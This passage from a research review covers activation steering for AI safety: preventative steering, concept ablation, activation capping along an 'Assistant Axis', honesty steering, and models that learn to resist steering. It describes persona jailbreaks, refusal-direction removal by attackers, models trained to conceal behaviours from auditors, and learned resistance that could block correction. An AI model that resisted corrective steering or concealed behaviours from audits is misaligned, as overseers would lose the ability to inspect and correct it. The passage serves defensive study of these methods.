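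Grant and colleagues observed this reversal in the first training updates, which pushed the activations towards the trait without the vector and away from it with the vector. After training with the vector, the activations lay 7.0 units below the original model's along the trait direction, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left them 5.7 units above. In a separate test without a vector, they forced the relevant part of the training signal to point away from the trait at every layer, and the "evil" score fell from 90.0 to 0.5.

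This reversal is only part of the explanation. When they deleted that part of the signal during preventative steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the score without a defence. At the strength they used, the vector also made the training data harder to predict, about as much as a random vector did. This is evidence against another common explanation, that the vector accounts for the trait in the data and so leaves less for the weights to learn.

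Preventative steering works because the model compensates for the added vector, but the same compensation would be a problem when training a model to resist steering. A model always trained with the same vector could learn to subtract a fixed amount from its activations, and would then misbehave when the vector was removed. To prevent this, JacoDuToit's recipe varies the vectors and leaves about 30% of examples unsteered.

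Preventative steering can also suppress things the developer wants. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, the model wrote in capitals 99.4% of the time when trained without the vector but only 50.8% when trained with it. Protection also varied between traits. A vector for hallucination (making things up) lowered that trait's score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions instead of adding them. The developer identifies directions that represent an unwanted concept and projects them out of the residual stream during both the forward and backward passes of fine-tuning, so the model cannot use them to fit the data. The developer removes the projection after training.

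Concept ablation performs the same operation on the forward pass as DeepRefusal, but it removes a direction that supports bad behaviour rather than good. DeepRefusal still rewards the good behaviour after removing the direction, so the model learns other ways to produce it. In concept ablation, the data may still reward the bad behaviour. DeepRefusal's success therefore suggests a risk, because a model that can rebuild refusal without its main direction may also be able to learn an unwanted trait through directions that the developer failed to remove.

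In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared preventative steering and concept ablation on data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general, as models can after narrow training on bad advice. Across nine such tests with five model families, preventative steering was among the best existing methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. Concept ablation did less well on average. The margins of error were wide, and the ranking changed from test to test.

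Their own method replaces the vector with a low-rank adapter that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter while training a second one on the mixed data, then discard the first. This method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering, but its basic version also preserved less of the wanted ones. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, and random vectors had also failed to protect Grant and colleagues' model, so in both cases the protection depended on the perturbation inducing the trait itself.

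## Correcting internal states from outside, and the conflict with learned resistance

Developers can also protect a model without training it to recover, by measuring its activations while it runs and moving them back when they leave a safe range. The developers decide what counts as a good state, and the model's weights don't change. But this works only if the correction affects the model's behaviour, and a model that has learned to undo changes to its activations might undo the correction too.

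### A direction for the default persona

To correct a model's internal state, a developer has to know which direction to shift it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a chat model's usual helpful character from the other characters it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers in each role to the same 240 questions.
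2. A judge model discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
3. They also averaged the activations from answers to the same questions when the model spoke as itself.
4. The axis is the difference

v = (average as itself) − (average over roles)

calculated separately at each layer.

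A difference between two averages exists whether or not the model uses it. This one lay close to the direction along which the role vectors varied most, and pushing activations along it changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and pushed it away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the Assistant end reduced the success of jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which otherwise worked 65 to 89% of the time.

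### How conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether the model was conscious.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, even though its movement looks like compounding error. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because users also react to what the model writes.

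Ordinary requests can return a jailbroken model to its normal state. A jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. After some practical questions about researching investments, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the replays.

Models may drift more during coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured the behaviour of four Claude models in long coding sessions. Sonnet 4.5 passed the study's threshold for drift at the first step, Haiku 4.5 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 never did in 1,500 steps. The study used different models and a different measure from Lu and colleagues, so its results do not contradict theirs. But Sonnet 4.5's drift at the first step cannot have come from errors that build up slowly.

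Distance from the Assistant also predicts harm only roughly. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end.

### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a rule they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

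Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position along it that the rule allows. If τ is 10 and an activation is at 4, the rule adds 6v to bring it up to 10. If the activation is at 12, the rule leaves it unchanged. An ordinary steering vector would shift the activation in both cases.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in a large set of normal and role-play answers. Capping was useful only when it covered several neighbouring layers, possibly because later layers partly cancel or rewrite a change made at a single layer. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

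Capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The jailbreaks originally worked at least 65% of the time, so at least a quarter still work with capping.

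The evidence on drift in ordinary conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the message as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers replayed the user's original messages, so the test cannot show how the conversation would have gone if the user had been replying to the capped model. They did not measure how often capping prevents harm in such conversations.

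### Steering only the tokens that need it

Capping holds a model near its usual character, whereas Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) targeted honesty specifically in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts, identical except for a final instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect.

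The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the activations behind the honest and dishonest answers. It supplies a direction v and also a boundary m, so each token's position ρ = h · v shows which side it is on. They compared three corrections:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering moves each token with ρ < m to a fixed point on the honest side.
- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ)v to each token with ρ < m. With α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

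With m = 2 and α = 1, mirror steering moves a token from −1 to 5, but one at 1.9 only to 2.1. The best setting for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B was α = 4, which pushes tokens well past their mirror image but still moves borderline ones very little. These are the judge's scores out of 100 for that model:

| Instruction and steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest | 93 | 95 |
| Told to deflect | 24 | 94 |
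| Told to deflect, uniform steering | 75 | 89 |
| Told to deflect, target steering | 77 | 87 |
| Told to deflect, mirror steering | 62 | 89 |

These figures come from steering both the prompt and the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, honesty reached just 38 to 42. The model could still attend to the dishonest instruction through the prompt's stored keys and values, which were unchanged.

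The steering methods differ greatly in usefulness, which the coherence scores don't show. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred Llama's answers with mirror steering to its unsteered answers about 42% of the time, compared with about 9% for uniform or target steering. A rate of 50% would mean no change. Many activations from ordinary requests lay near or below the honesty boundary, so target steering moved them a long way unnecessarily. In Qwen3.6-27B, all three methods again restored much of the honesty, and target steering did not damage general ability.

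The same honesty direction also worked in settings unlike the 50 scenarios:

| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty when instructed to lie about known facts (MASK) | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of Among Us won by the honest side, with only the liars steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

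In the last row, fine-tuning had made the model broadly misaligned, but the steering direction came from the model before fine-tuning. Steering raised the model's honesty well above the original 56.3% in that experiment, so it improved on the original behaviour rather than restoring it. The model's other values recovered less. On a general test, misaligned answers fell only from 41% to 24% with target steering and to 21% with mirror steering.

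The method also helped auditors find 80 to 90% of the behaviours that developers had trained models to conceal, compared with about 40% using an earlier honesty-steering tool.

Steering for honesty in Among Us overrode something the players were supposed to do, because lying is part of the game. Steering one trait can also change others. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark of five steering methods, found changes in behaviours that the methods had not targeted, and the size of these changes varied between models.

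### When resistance blocks correction

McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself while being steered. They point out that this could also interfere with helpful steering, because the model cannot distinguish a beneficial disturbance from a hostile one.

Training for resistance could make it harder to correct a model by steering. Suppose the later layers learn to remove 80% of any change along the honesty direction. Pushes towards lying and towards honesty would then both have a fifth of their former effect. A developer could steer five times harder, but this might make the text incoherent. JacoDuToit's training rewarded the model for giving the same answers it gives without steering, whichever vector was applied, and did not mark any vectors as legitimate.

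Capping might work better against learned resistance than a fixed vector, because it measures the activations again at each layer and raises any that fall below the floor. But a model could learn behaviour that no longer depends on its position along the axis. Capping would then keep the measurement normal without changing the behaviour.

The severity of the conflict is unknown. McKenzie and colleagues list resistance to safety-relevant steering as an open question, and JacoDuToit tested only factual questions. The conflict probably matters most in audits. If honesty steering makes a model reveal a concealed behaviour, training the model to resist steering could help keep that behaviour hidden.

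### Which values recovery restores

When the undisturbed model supplies the training target, even perfect recovery only restores that model's values, including their flaws. Herbster and colleagues' financially fine-tuned model, for example, gives many dishonest answers. Training it to give its usual answers under steering would teach it to resist the vector that makes it honest.

Capping has the same limitation, because Lu and colleagues define the axis by the model's default persona. They treat building a good persona and keeping the model in it as separate problems, and warn that the default persona could have unwanted traits.

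The objection is weaker when the target doesn't come from the original model. RECAP rewarded safe final answers, whatever the original model would have said, and it made models safer even when nobody disturbed their reasoning. In honesty steering, researchers set the target by choosing honest and dishonest examples. In both cases, the quality of the result is limited by how well people specify the good behaviour.

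Training on a model's own answers may not preserve its values exactly. Banks and Huang, in *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, used a small adapter to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly misaligned, then trained it on its own outputs for ten rounds without any outside signal. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 23% of its starting value. This suggests that the model moved partway back towards its original values, though most of the misalignment remained.

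### Resisting only harmful directions

One way to avoid the conflict is to train a model to resist only changes that developers never want. DeepRefusal and a related method by Yu and colleagues do roughly this, training models to resist removal of the refusal direction. Their results show that a model can be trained to resist a chosen edit, but not that it still responds normally to helpful steering, which the proposal also requires.

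A list of harmful directions will also be incomplete, and an attacker can look for one that is missing. Whether an edit is harmful depends not only on the direction but on who makes the edit and why, which cannot be read from the activations. An attacker removes the refusal direction to get dangerous help, but Macar and colleagues removed it to study whether a model can report on its internal states.

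### A separate channel for control

Another solution is to give developers their own way to control the model and train it to resist everything else. In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues built a language model, Mancelle-3B, with such a channel. An ordinary model's guess about what kind of text it is in, which anyone who writes the context can sway, is the last factor in

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

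where the sum runs over the possible kinds of text f. Suppose the text so far looks 90% likely to come from an encyclopedia. A few chatty sentences could lower that to 10%, and the model's style would change with it. If the developer supplies f directly, the last factor disappears and the text can no longer change it.

In Mancelle-3B, f is a set of features describing the next stretch of text, chosen from a vocabulary of 844. One network processes these features, and a second network, which writes the text, can read the result but not alter it. The model learned to rely on this channel during pretraining, partly because the researchers spliced documents together so that the earlier text poorly predicted what came next.

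The researchers then steered models towards various concepts and let attackers add text to each request to cancel the steering. A judge scored how strongly the concept still appeared. When another language model wrote the added text, Mancelle-3B kept 88 to 92% of its concept score, depending on how they had set the channel. Two ordinary models that received the concept as an instruction in the prompt kept 26% and 19%.

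That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the channel. A version of Pythia 2.8B that the researchers fine-tuned to follow steering instructions kept 85%, almost as much as Mancelle-3B, but it did worse under stronger attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts in Pythia, but for only 2 of 37 in Mancelle-3B. When the attackers used gradients to optimise the added input, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its score, while Pythia kept no more than 42%. Of two models with about 400 million parameters each, trained on the same data, the one with the channel also kept much more of its steering.

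The channel resists hostile text but does not protect against edited activations. Castillo and colleagues report that adding vectors to the residual stream weakens their steering about as much as it weakens ordinary steering. They have not tested the channel in combination with training to resist hostile vectors, and their tests covered general concepts rather than values such as honesty. Their model's MMLU accuracy was slightly lower than the fine-tuned Pythia's, at 35.0% compared with 38.6%, which the researchers attribute to repeating their training data nearly ten times.

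A channel's security also depends on who can access it. A company that runs its own model can keep users away from the controls, but anyone with the weights of an open model can set them. Similarly, a company could simply remove a resistance adapter before steering, but an attacker with the weights could remove it too.

### Retraining where change is wanted

A developer could also accept that a resistant model is hard to steer, and retrain it whenever its behaviour needs to change. Text-based recovery training does not prevent such retraining. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama 2 on harmful answers, the recovery training slowed the change in behaviour but did not block it. Recovery training might also slow changes that the developer wants. None of these experiments retrained a model that had learned to resist steering vectors.

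Retraining can override an internal edit without removing it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built the removal of the refusal direction d into the weights of five models. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they used

W′ = W − d dᵀW

which stops the matrix from writing anything along d. In two of the models they removed only part of this component. They then trained the models further, either on ordinary example answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused.

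| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then example answers | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Training on example answers undid an average of 69% of the edit's effect, although the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. After this training, the edited models still refused only 61% of harmful requests on average, compared with 94% for unedited models trained the same way. Reinforcement learning undid only 2% of the effect, but it used different data, so the type of training may not explain the difference.

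Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any experiment, including those that made answers shorter. It did change what the matrices write along the edited direction, but the pattern of these changes was almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The restored refusals must therefore depend largely on other pathways, which Glass and colleagues did not trace.

The behaviour that came back in this case was a good one, but ordinary fine-tuning might restore a harmful behaviour that a developer had edited out in the same way, especially if the new data contained a few examples of it. Checking that the edit was still in the weights would not reveal the change, so Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour again after further training.

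They also suspect that steering along the original direction would no longer control the restored behaviour, but they did not test this. If they are right, routine fine-tuning can accidentally make a model resistant to steering. Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction still worked after later fine-tuning, but nobody had removed that direction beforehand, so the model did not have to learn the behaviour without it.
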